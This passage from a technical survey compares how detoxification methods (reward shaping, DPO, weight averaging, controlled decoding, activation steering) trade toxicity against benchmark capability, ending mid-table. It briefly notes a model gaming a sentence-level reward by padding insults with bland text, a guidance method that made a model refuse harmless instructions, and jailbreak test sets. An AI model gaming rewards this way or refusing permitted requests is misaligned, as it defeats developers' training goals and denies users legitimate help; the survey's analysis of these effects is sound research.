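Wu and colleagues instead ran the classifier after every sentence and set the reward to the fall in toxicity since the previous one. Suppose the score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty. They add up to −0.6, the negative of the whole text's score. The training goal is therefore the same as with a whole-text reward, and only the division of the reward among sentences changes.

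Toxicity fell faster with sentence rewards, and perplexity hardly rose. The results are averages of three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this literature. Sentence rewards require more calls to the classifier. A model can also exploit a small loophole by padding an insult with bland text, which dilutes the score and earns reward, as in the third sentence of the example.

The same subtraction would work after every token, but it would need a classifier call for each one, and scores for half-finished sentences are probably less reliable.

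### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but uses no sampling or separate reward during training. The developer collects pairs of continuations in advance, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model on them directly.

The method follows from the ideal solution above. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the probabilities of the ideal model:

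r(x,y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for both continuations of a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO assumes that the chance of preferring y₊ to y₋ is σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss for one pair is then

−ln σ(β ln(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − β ln(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)))

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training multiplies the probability of the harmless continuation by 1.5 and halves that of the toxic one. The difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.405 + 0.693) = 0.110, and the loss falls to 0.640.

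Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO on GPT-2 medium and then examined what had changed inside it. They made 24,576 training pairs by having the model continue Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once while steered towards toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Average toxicity on the most provocative RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

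GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 4,096 units. A unit turns on when the model's internal signal matches its key vector, and adds its value vector to the signal, which makes certain words more probable. Lee and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognize toxic comments from these signals, then searched for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the detector's weight vector. Several of them strongly promoted swearwords or insults.

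DPO barely changed these vectors. The cosine similarity between each set of weights before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the direction is identical. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the signal, which then matched the keys of the toxic units less closely, so those units activated less.

A model whose weights barely change should keep most of its capabilities, but Lee and colleagues did not test knowledge or reasoning, and they measured perplexity only on Wikipedia, the source of their training prompts. They suspect that the KL term in the objective keeps the weight changes small and spread out. The finding is less encouraging for safety, because they restored the original level of toxicity with a small edit to the weights and no retraining.

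### The alignment tax in broader safety training

Developers usually train modern models to be both helpful and harmless, rather than just less toxic, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Most direct measurements of capability loss come from this broader training. Lin and colleagues report that OpenAI noticed a significant alignment tax, or loss of capability from alignment training, when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. OpenAI tried to reduce this loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

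Lin and colleagues studied the problem in OpenLLaMA-3B, mainly using rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those answers. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only commonsense reasoning early in training would have concluded that the training improved general capability.

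They then compared remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the loss of capability, and all gave up some reward in exchange. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the models before and after training:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

If a weight was 0.50 before reinforcement learning and 0.60 after, averaging with α = 0.2 gives 0.52. Averaging takes no further training, so a developer can test many values of α in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. But their formula then gives the old weights 80% of the average, which probably lowers the reward in some cases. Trying a range of values is safer than copying theirs.

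Averaging also did much better than a stronger KL penalty. With PPO, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 recovered some capability, but with a greater loss of reward than averaging. Mixing in pretraining text, even four times as much as the alignment data, beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on commonsense reasoning and translation. The added text came to about 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the tokens used in pretraining, so it may have contained very little that exercised some abilities.

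A refined version uses a different α for each third of the layers. Lin and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 and commonsense accuracy from 66.3% to 66.6%. GPT-4 also preferred the model's answers to its own slightly more often. These gains are small, and without scores from before DPO, we can't tell how much of the lost capability was recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that the remedies it covers don't eliminate the loss.

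### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter models to refuse harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples rather than reinforcement learning. One dataset paired each request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. Training on it cut the harmful answers of one model, s1.1-32B, from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on a second dataset, with long chains of thought, lowered accuracy only to 56.3% but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

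The short thoughts probably taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt most on difficult problems. The second dataset barely affected a DeepSeek model, whose accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by one point. Another DeepSeek model had generated that dataset, so Huang and colleagues guessed that training text does less damage when it resembles the model's own output.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite three safety datasets in its own words and then trained it on the rewritten data. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

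| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewording recovered much of the loss, but at least nine points of it remained in every case. Not all of the loss was in reasoning ability. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, less than half of what random guessing would score, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused or reached the 5,000-token limit.

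In reinforcement learning, the model trains from the start on samples in its own wording, which may help explain why the losses in *SAVeR²* are much smaller. Sun and colleagues trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with a single reward for safe answers, using PPO and GRPO. GRPO is a variant of PPO that uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. They also tested their full method, which combines four safety rewards, a mix of safety and reasoning problems, and the gradient correction described above. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, followed by the MMLU score.

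| Model size | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.0 / 41.4 | 92.8 / 37.3 | 93.2 / 38.0 | 98.0 / 40.0 |
| 7B | 53.2 / 48.6 | 98.4 / 48.9 | 99.2 / 43.9 | 98.4 / 50.4 |
| 14B | 56.0 / 67.7 | 99.2 / 69.6 | 95.2 / 64.6 | 100.0 / 64.6 |

GRPO lowered MMLU scores by three to five points at every model size. PPO lowered them by four points in the smallest model and not at all in the others. Both methods lowered the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by between 0.9 and 3.8 points. One of the five, AIME24, has only 30 questions, and a single answer on it changes the average by 0.7 points, so only the larger losses are likely to be real.

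*SAVeR²* overstates its results when it says the full method effectively eliminates the tax. The 14B model still lost three points on MMLU, and the 7B model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The reported percentages fit a test of 166 problems, which would mean a drop from 66 correct solutions to 56. By the same estimate, the model solved 54 when trained without the gradient correction and 50 when trained without the reasoning problems. Including those problems seems to have helped more than correcting the gradients, but differences of two to six problems are too small to settle it.

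## Controlled decoding

Like reinforcement learning, controlled decoding aims to balance low toxicity against similarity to the original model, but it works while the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can therefore adjust its strength for each request or switch it off. It requires extra computation for every token, and it can reduce capability because a signal trained only on toxicity influences every word the model writes.

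### Five ways to rescore the next token

At each step, the model assigns a probability P to every candidate token. A second signal then gives each candidate a score s, and the software calculates

new probability = P × exp(s) / Z

As in the reinforcement learning formula, Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If every candidate has the same score, the probabilities do not change.

Most methods rescore only tokens that already have a fairly high probability under the model, such as the top 20. Liu and colleagues discard the rest before applying the scores. Otherwise, the helper models could promote words that are typical of online comments but make no sense in the context.

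Their method, DExperts, uses the score

s = α × ln(P₊/P₋)

P₊ is the token's probability under the harmless helper (the "expert"), P₋ is its probability under the toxic helper (the "anti-expert"), and α sets how strongly the helpers change the probabilities. The "grabbed" example in the first section used α = 1, but the toxicity experiments used α = 2, which squares each factor. In the example, α = 2 would give "her" a factor of 1/9 and the other two words a factor of 4, so the new probabilities would be 0.04 for "her", 0.72 for "his" and 0.24 for "the".

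The harmless helper improves the results even though the toxic one already identifies the words to avoid. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the base model, toxicity probability rose from 12.8% to 19.1%, and the perplexity of the output rose from 32.4 to 52.0. Both helpers produce text in the style of online comments, so dividing one's word probabilities by the other's mostly cancels that style and leaves the difference in toxicity. Without the harmless helper, the method also steers away from the vocabulary of ordinary comments.

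Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replace the two helpers with one small reward model. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on two million comments with human toxicity ratings, training it to predict a comment's final rating from each opening portion of the comment, so it can score unfinished text. For each candidate token, the model assigns a reward ρ between 0 (toxic) and 1 (harmless) to the text so far plus that token, and the score is s = β × ρ. A higher β here means stronger guidance, the opposite of its role in the reinforcement learning formulas.

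SASA, from Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, needs no second model. Ko and colleagues run the base model over labelled comments and record its internal signal g at the last token of each. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average signals for harmless and toxic comments and Σ is their shared covariance matrix, the direction that best separates the two groups is

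w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2

A candidate's margin is its signed distance along w from the midpoint between the two averages, and it is positive on the harmless side. A softmax converts the candidates' margins into shares that sum to one. Each candidate's score is β times its share. Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between the expected share and the KL divergence from the original model, which makes it a single-token version of the ideal distribution in reinforcement learning. The proof covers one token at a time, so it doesn't guarantee the best complete text.

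Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) introduce NADO in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. The method uses a yes/no test of the finished text, which for toxicity could be whether a classifier scores it below 0.5. The base model writes many sample texts, and a helper model learns from them to estimate the chance R that an unfinished text will end up passing. NADO multiplies each candidate token's probability by its R and renormalises, so s = ln R. With perfect estimates, the result would be the same as letting the base model write freely and discarding every text that fails.

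Suppose the finished text passes half the time after "he grabbed her" and 98% of the time after "he grabbed his" or "he grabbed the". Multiplying each word's original probability by its pass rate gives 0.300 for "her", 0.294 for "his" and 0.098 for "the". Dividing by their sum turns these into probabilities of 0.43, 0.42 and 0.14. "Her" stays the most likely word because many sentences that use it are harmless. The original NADO experiments controlled which words a text had to include and how formal a translation was, not toxicity. *DiNADO* (2023) describes flaws in the design and proposes fixes. A later section covers how much NADO lowered two models' benchmark scores.

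In DSCD, the second signal comes from the model's own earlier layers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, turn the signals at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model ended there. They then pick out three layers:

- The "toxic layer" is the one where the signals for safe and unsafe text differ most.
- The "safety layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's.
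- The "hallucination layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's.

For each token, the method adds the probabilities from the toxic and hallucination layers, subtracts the safety layer's probability, and divides the final layer's probability by the result. This makes a token less likely if the toxic layer gives it a high probability. As printed, the formula can require the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so it is worth checking the published code before using the method.

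### How a harmless answer can change

Controlled decoding shares a weakness with reinforcement learning, because classifiers give slightly different scores to equally harmless texts.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, A, a probability of 0.40 and gives B 0.35. A NADO-style helper estimates that the finished text has a 0.80 chance of being non-toxic after A and a 0.95 chance after B. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.320 for A and 0.333 for B, so software that picks the most probable answer switches to B. Neither letter is toxic, but the helper may have learned an accidental pattern, since "A" is also the first word of many insults.

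With these ratings, the answer flips only if A's original probability is less than 19% higher than B's, because 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. If the model's probabilities are accurate, A is right 40% of the time and B 35%, so each flip loses only 0.05 correct answers on average. About 8% of all questions would have to flip this way to lower a benchmark score by 0.4 points.

Stronger guidance can overturn confident answers too. If A and B had rewards of 0.80 and 0.95 in reward-augmented decoding with β = 50, the odds of B relative to A would rise by a factor of exp(50 × 0.15), or about 1,800. B would become more likely than A even if the model had given A a probability of 0.95 and B only 0.01. Deng and Raffel's reward model has a mean squared error of 0.0147 on test comments, or a typical error of about 0.12, so error alone could plausibly produce a gap of 0.15 between two harmless texts. However, the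 errors should partly cancel when two candidates differ by a single token.

Ko and colleagues give an example in which SASA sharply changed the probabilities of harmless words. After a prompt that ended in a comma, Llama-2-7B gave "and" a probability of 0.58, "which" 0.31 and "even" 0.04. With SASA, "even" rose to 0.99 and "and" fell to zero. The prompt contained a swearword, so the text might well have continued angrily, but none of these words is an insult. SASA affected the sentence's grammar as well as its tone.

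A threshold avoids most of this. Suppose the software penalises a candidate only if its estimated chance of leading to toxic text is above 0.5. The estimates are 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so neither gets a penalty and the probabilities stay at 0.40 and 0.35. The classifier's small errors then matter only if they push a candidate over the threshold. A threshold doesn't help with large errors, such as a high toxicity score for any text containing the word "gay".

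The threshold also has to mark a fixed level of toxicity. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study a threshold chosen instead to maximize the average reward. They prove that the best bounded reward is zero for responses below a threshold and the maximum for those above it, and that this threshold equals the guided model's average reward. In the multiple-choice example, that average must lie between 0.80 and 0.95, so A would get no bonus and B would get the full bonus. This kind of threshold would therefore make the flip more likely.

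### An MMLU test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Coroi (2026) tested both always-on and thresholded guidance on a fairly modern model. At each step, the open classifier Detoxify scored the model's 20 most probable tokens for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats and profanity. A separate classifier, Perspective, scored the finished responses.

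The aim was to match the tastes of individual users. Coroi took these from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated AI responses, and calculated how strongly each user disliked each kind of toxicity. The three versions of the method used these weights differently:

- M1 always subtracts a penalty from a token's log probability. The penalty is 30,000 times the weighted sum of its six Detoxify scores.
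- M2 works in the same way, with a slightly higher strength, but switches itself off for users who have accepted fairly toxic responses.
- M3 penalises a token only for the kinds of toxicity on which it scores above the user's threshold. The penalty grows with the square of the logarithm of the score divided by the threshold.

M1 can be sensitive to tiny differences between harmless tokens. With a weight of 0.03 for insults, a difference of 0.001 in the insult score changes the penalty by 30,000 × 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.9, and the odds between two tokens by a factor of 2.5. With the same weight, a strength of 75 and a threshold of 0.02, M3 gives no penalty to a token that scores 0.01, but makes one that scores 0.04 about a third as likely and one that scores 0.2 about 150,000 times less likely.

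Coroi gave each version the same 1,000 MMLU questions and asked for a single-letter answer. MMLU questions don't come from a particular user, so the test used average weights and thresholds.

| Version | MMLU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 66.1% | 30.6 |
| M1, always on | 65.7% | 13–15 |
| M2, off for tolerant users | 65.4% | 13–15 |
| M3, threshold | 65.7% | 13–15 |

The guided models answered between four and seven fewer questions correctly. The thesis gives no error bars. With this many questions, even a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points, so the true loss could be zero or well over a point. To narrow this range, Coroi would need to publish how many questions each guided model got right that the unguided model missed, and the reverse.

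M3 lost exactly as much as M1, so the experiment provides no evidence that a threshold protects capability. It isn't good evidence against thresholds either, because the noise is larger than any plausible difference between the versions. M3 also used a very low threshold for MMLU, 0.022, and plenty of harmless text scores above that.

The reduction in toxicity was small too. Coroi measured the average distance between each response's six Perspective scores and those of the response the user had accepted. M1 reduced this distance by 21%, but only from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the unguided response was more toxic than the accepted one, M1 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.054 to 0.039. Most PRISM prompts are harmless, so there was little toxicity to remove, and M3 could affect the output on only about 13% of the prompts. These results therefore can't show how much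 a large reduction in toxicity would harm general capability.

Guidance can also damage a single-letter answer at only one token. If it made one harmful substitution per thousand tokens, it would spoil about one single-letter answer in a thousand, but 86% of 2,000-token worked solutions would contain at least one harmful substitution. Many of those might be easy to recover from, though.

Some of the changes in Coroi's sample responses affect meaning as well as tone. When asked why people hate Donald Trump, the unguided model gave an answer that mentioned "racist, sexist, and xenophobic language" and accusations of corruption. The guided model's answer mentioned "inflammatory language" and policies that people saw as anti-immigrant. Neither MMLU nor perplexity would show this change in meaning.

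Coroi trained a classifier to choose the right guidance strength for each prompt. It was always right on its training data but only 51% to 63% accurate on new users, and its choices gave worse results than no guidance. Coroi attributes this to the data, because people rated PRISM's responses mainly for helpfulness.

### General-task results for SASA and DSCD

Ko and colleagues tested SASA for toxicity, perplexity and running time, but not for knowledge or reasoning. With β = 100, it lowered Llama-2-7B's toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 19.0% to 3.5%, while the perplexity of the output under Llama-2-70B rose from 5.1 to 7.3. On especially provocative prompts, SASA's strongest setting lowered the toxicity probability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89% to 17%. That is a much larger effect than in Coroi's experiment with the same model, but without benchmark scores, we can't tell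 how it affected the model's general capability.

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on general tasks. They used a language model to compare DSCD's responses to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with those of an older OpenAI model. The language model also checked DSCD's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | AlpacaEval wins, before | AlpacaEval wins, with DSCD | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, with DSCD |
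|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B (uncensored chat) | 6.0% | 7.0% | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 39.3% | 41.8% | 43.1% | 48.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

Every score rose, but most of the percentages are consistent with tests of only 130 to 200 questions. At that size, Qwen2's five-point gain on TruthfulQA is about one standard error in an unpaired comparison. The gains may also have little to do with toxicity. DSCD takes its "hallucination layer" from DOLA, a method for making models more factual, and that part alone could improve TruthfulQA scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that DSCD doesn't harm general performance, which is reasonable for these two tests, but they did not test MMLU, mathematics or coding.

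However, the paper reports that fluency scores on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests, fell for all four models when DSCD was used alone. Mistral's score, for example, fell from 7.2 to about 6.1. SafeEdit and most of the paper's other safety tests measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests, so they provide little evidence about insults or hate speech.

In one comparison, SafeDecoding, a rival method that relies on an extra safety-trained model, clearly reduced usefulness. Llama2-7B-chat apparently answered 94% of harmless AlpacaEval instructions without guidance, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding. The paper labels these figures as attack success rates, which for harmless instructions presumably means the share that the model didn't refuse. The percentages fit a sample of 49 instructions, so the model refused about eight more with SafeDecoding than without guidance.

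### A replication of DExperts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest GPT-2 and the original helper models. They generated one continuation for each prompt in a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Without DExperts, 4.2% of the continuations scored as toxic, and with it none did. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of the continuations generated with DExperts scored as toxic.

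The replication confirms that DExperts greatly reduces overt toxicity, but its other conclusions are less certain. Surana and colleagues describe the 1.5% rate on ToxiGen as a gap in robustness against subtle hate speech, but they give no ToxiGen result for the unguided model, so how much DExperts improved on it is unknown. They also scored these texts with Perspective, which they acknowledge may miss implicit hate, so the true rate may be higher.

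The paper first used the original strength of α = 2 but lowered it to 1.5 because the text was repetitive. It also added a repetition penalty, which reduces the probability of tokens the model has already used. The settings for the unguided model don't list this penalty, so it may account for part of the difference. The paper says DExperts maintains acceptable quality but reports neither perplexity nor benchmark accuracy. The need for two adjustments to stop repetition suggests some loss of quality.

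### What strong guidance does to text

Deng and Raffel provide the clearest evidence that text gets worse as guidance gets stronger. They applied reward-augmented decoding to LLaMA-65B at five strengths. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct two-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| β | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 21.5% | 10.4 | 0.80 |
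| 20 | 13.9% | 11.3 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 10.8% | 11.6 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 5.5% | 14.6 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 | 0.70 |

The first 13 points of toxicity reduction raise perplexity by 18%. The last 3.6 points nearly double it and make the text noticeably more repetitive. The three smaller LLaMA models show the same pattern, so a larger base model doesn't prevent the damage. Developers can limit the damage by finding the point where perplexity starts to climb steeply, here somewhere above 200, and staying well below it.

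The same β of 100 had a much larger effect on GPT-2 Large, lowering toxicity probability from 25.7% to 0.5%. Deng and Raffel suggest that the reward model works less well with LLaMA because the two models tokenize text differently. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model. DExperts has the stricter requirement that its helper models share the base model's vocabulary, because it combines their probabilities token by token.

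Adding a word blocklist to SASA can raise perplexity more than increasing SASA's strength (β) does. On provocative prompts, Llama-2-7B with SASA at β = 500 had a toxicity probability of 45% and a perplexity of 7.2. When Ko and colleagues also banned 403 words, toxicity probability fell to 8%, but perplexity rose to 19.7.

Average perplexity can hide broken responses. Coroi's M1 raised it only from 2.05 to 2.24, but at strengths above 45,000 some responses had a perplexity of more than 110. Developers should therefore check the worst few percent of outputs as well as the mean.

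Like *Quark*, the SASA paper by Ko and colleagues copies the DExperts perplexity of 32.4 into a table with a mismatched baseline. Unguided GPT-2 Large scores only 6.6 in that table, which makes DExperts look far less fluent than SASA. Relative to their own baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and SASA's strongest setting raised it by 83%.

The number of candidates also affects fluency. In Deng and Raffel's experiments with GPT-2 Large at β = 10, allowing 50 candidates instead of 20 raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9, a bigger change than they saw from raising β from 10 to 200 with 20 candidates. Some of a method's apparent fluency may come from discarding unlikely words, so a fair comparison needs the same limit on the unguided model.

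### Speed

Controlled decoding requires extra computation for every token, while training methods add none when the finished model runs. The table shows each method's operation count or running time as a multiple of that for ordinary decoding. The operation counts are derived from Deng and Raffel's figures, and the running times are from Ko and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, operations | GPT-2 Large, time | 7B Llama, operations | 7B Llama, time | LLaMA-65B, operations |
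|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 3.0 | not reported | 1.2 | not reported | 1.02 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| SASA | not reported | 1.4 | not reported | 1.1 | not reported |

The helper stays the same size when the base model grows, so it adds only a few percent more computation to a large model. PPLM, an older method, runs calculations backwards through the base model itself and takes about four times as many operations at any size.

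Running times can be much longer than operation counts suggest. Reward-augmented decoding should add about a quarter to the work of a 7B model, but it nearly doubled the running time in a test by Ko and colleagues. They did not reuse the reward model's earlier calculations, an optimisation that Deng and Raffel designed the method around. In Coroi's experiment, guided decoding produced 21 to 29 tokens per second with 5 candidates, but only 7 to 10 with 50. The toxicity results were broadly similar, so a small number of candidates is a sensible default.

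Surana and colleagues measured the largest slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation with DExperts. The method runs three models of equal size in this set-up, which should take about three times as long as one model, so an inefficient implementation probably explains much of the remaining slowdown. They also found that ToxiGen prompts took 3.2 seconds and concluded that the method works harder on difficult prompts. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens for these prompts instead of 20, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

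DSCD's overhead is smaller but inconsistent. The paper reports an overhead of about 2% for 7B models, but its timings range from 14% faster for one Llama model to 16% slower for Qwen2. Changes in response length could explain some of this variation.

Slower decoding can reduce capability directly if the model has a time limit. A reasoning model that decodes at half the speed can write a chain of thought only half as long before it has to answer. A benchmark without a time limit would not measure this loss.

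## Steering activations and editing weights

Activation steering and weight editing act earlier than controlled decoding, by changing the internal signals that produce a model's probabilities. Steering is as easy to adjust or switch off as controlled decoding, while weight editing makes a similar change permanent. Researchers often present both as precise, because toxicity seems to depend on a small part of the model. How much either method reduces general capability depends on what else that part of the model does.

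### Finding the parts linked to toxicity

The developer runs the model on a set of toxic sentences and a set of harmless ones, then looks for internal signals that differ between the two sets.

The smallest part to examine is a neuron, which produces one number for each token. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) treat every neuron outside the attention heads as a toxicity classifier. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments through each model and recorded each neuron's highest value on each comment. They then calculated the neuron's AUROC, the chance that its highest value is greater on a random toxic comment than on a random harmless one. A neuron that carries no information about toxicity scores 0.5.

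In inference-time intervention, a widely used form of steering, the developer trains a small linear classifier (a probe) on each attention head's output, which is a list of numbers, and picks the heads whose probes detect toxic text best. Developers can also compute a steering direction from a whole layer, usually by subtracting the layer's average signal for toxic text from its average for harmless text. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compares several such methods, including one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's signals into separate features.

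A neuron or head can recognize toxic text without helping to produce it. Toxic comments tend to be informal, for example, so a neuron that responds to slang would get a high AUROC. *CausalDetox* tries to avoid this problem by estimating how likely changing a head's output is to change whether the text is toxic. Silencing the 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B that ranked highest on this measure reduced toxicity by 16% and changed perplexity little. Silencing the 36 heads with the most accurate probes nearly doubled perplexity, and silencing only the top 12 of these made the model slightly more toxic.

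### Shifting or removing a direction

Steering adds a direction d to the signal x at a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αd

Here d points from toxic towards harmless text. Inference-time intervention also multiplies the shift by the standard deviation of the head's output along d, so heads whose output normally varies more in that direction get a larger shift.

Projection removes a direction altogether. If t is the toxic direction, with length one, the developer subtracts the part of the signal that lies along it:

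x′ = x − (t·x)t

To make this permanent, the developer applies the same operation to a weight matrix W that writes to the signal:

W′ = (I − ttᵀ)W

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. After the edit, no input can make W write anything along t.

Suppose the signal has only two dimensions, the toxic direction is t = (1, 0), and the direction for human anatomy is m = (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap because their inner product is 0.6. A harmless medical text produces the signal 10m = (6, 8). Projecting out t leaves (0, 8), whose component along m is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, down from 10, so the anatomy signal has lost 36% of its strength. The same projection turns a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) into one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 3).

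The share lost is the square of the overlap, here 0.6². With an overlap of 0.1, the loss would be 1%, and two random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.02. Projection should therefore mainly affect closely related concepts. A fixed shift can damage distantly related concepts more than projection does. With an overlap of 0.1, moving the signal 5 units away from t lowers the anatomy component from 10 to 9.5, while projection lowers it to 9.9.

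Projection also gives the same result if t points the opposite way, because the two minus signs in ttᵀ cancel. This probably explains a result in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), which introduced a projection method called ProFS. Swapping the toxic and harmless labels on some training pairs made DPO work worse but had almost no effect on ProFS.

### Damping neurons with AURA

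The method from Suau and colleagues, AURA, weakens each neuron according to how well it detects toxicity. For every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5,

new output = 2(1 − AUROC) × old output

The method halves the output of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 and leaves the strongest toxicity neurons with only 20% to 30% of theirs. It has no strength setting to tune, and the developer can build the scaling into the weights so that the model runs as fast as before.

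AURA needs this gradual damping because it affects so many neurons. When Suau and colleagues instead set all the neurons scoring above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B, an open model, perplexity rose from 6 to over 1,000. Damping them all by the same factor was just as destructive. About half of all neurons unrelated to toxicity will score slightly above 0.5 by chance. With 2,500 comments, AURA would weaken each of these by roughly 2%.

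The table shows each measure before and after AURA. The toxicity column gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations. The average covers PIQA, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SIQA, a test about social situations.

| Model | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | Five-task average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% → 18.0% | 9.0 → 9.5 | 50.4 → 48.0 | 38.2 → 22.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% → 24.3% | 7.4 → 7.6 | 57.1 → 56.9 | 52.7 → 47.9 |
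| MPT-7B | 33.3% → 18.7% | 6.0 → 6.3 | 47.9 → 46.6 | 27.5 → 18.1 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% → 24.0% | 5.7 → 6.0 | 55.2 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% → 21.8% | 6.0 → 8.0 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 49.0 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0% → 17.3% | 6.2 → 7.0 | 57.3 → 57.2 | 59.3 → 56.7 |

Toxicity fell by a factor of 1.8 for MPT-7B, 2.1 for Falcon-7B and 1.7 for Llama 2. The average fell by about one point for MPT-7B and about two for Falcon-7B. For Llama 2, the paper reports a rise in the average of 0.3 points in its text, a rise of 0.2 in its detailed results and a fall of 0.2 in its main table. All three figures are too small to distinguish from zero.

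AURA barely lowered average scores, but it badly hurt factual recall. Falcon-7B lost 15.5 points on TriviaQA, about 40% of its correct answers, and MPT-7B lost 9.4. Gains of about five points on TruthfulQA partly offset these losses. Suau and colleagues attribute at least half of the TriviaQA drop to wordier answers, because the test marks "The Orioles come from Baltimore" wrong when the expected answer is "Baltimore". But after they corrected for this, Falcon-7B still lost about 9 points, so wordiness explains only about 40% of its drop.

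Llama 2's perplexity rose by a third, but its average score barely changed. The classifier that scored toxicity was trained on some of the same data that Suau and colleagues used to select neurons, but the toxicity results are still fairly convincing because human raters also found the altered models' text about half as toxic.

### Shifting attention heads with CausalDetox

*CausalDetox* shifts a few dozen attention heads and measures the effect on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The table gives average toxicity scores from the Detoxify classifier on ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites.

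| Heads | Strength | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, toxicity | Qwen-7B, GSM8K | Qwen-7B, toxicity |
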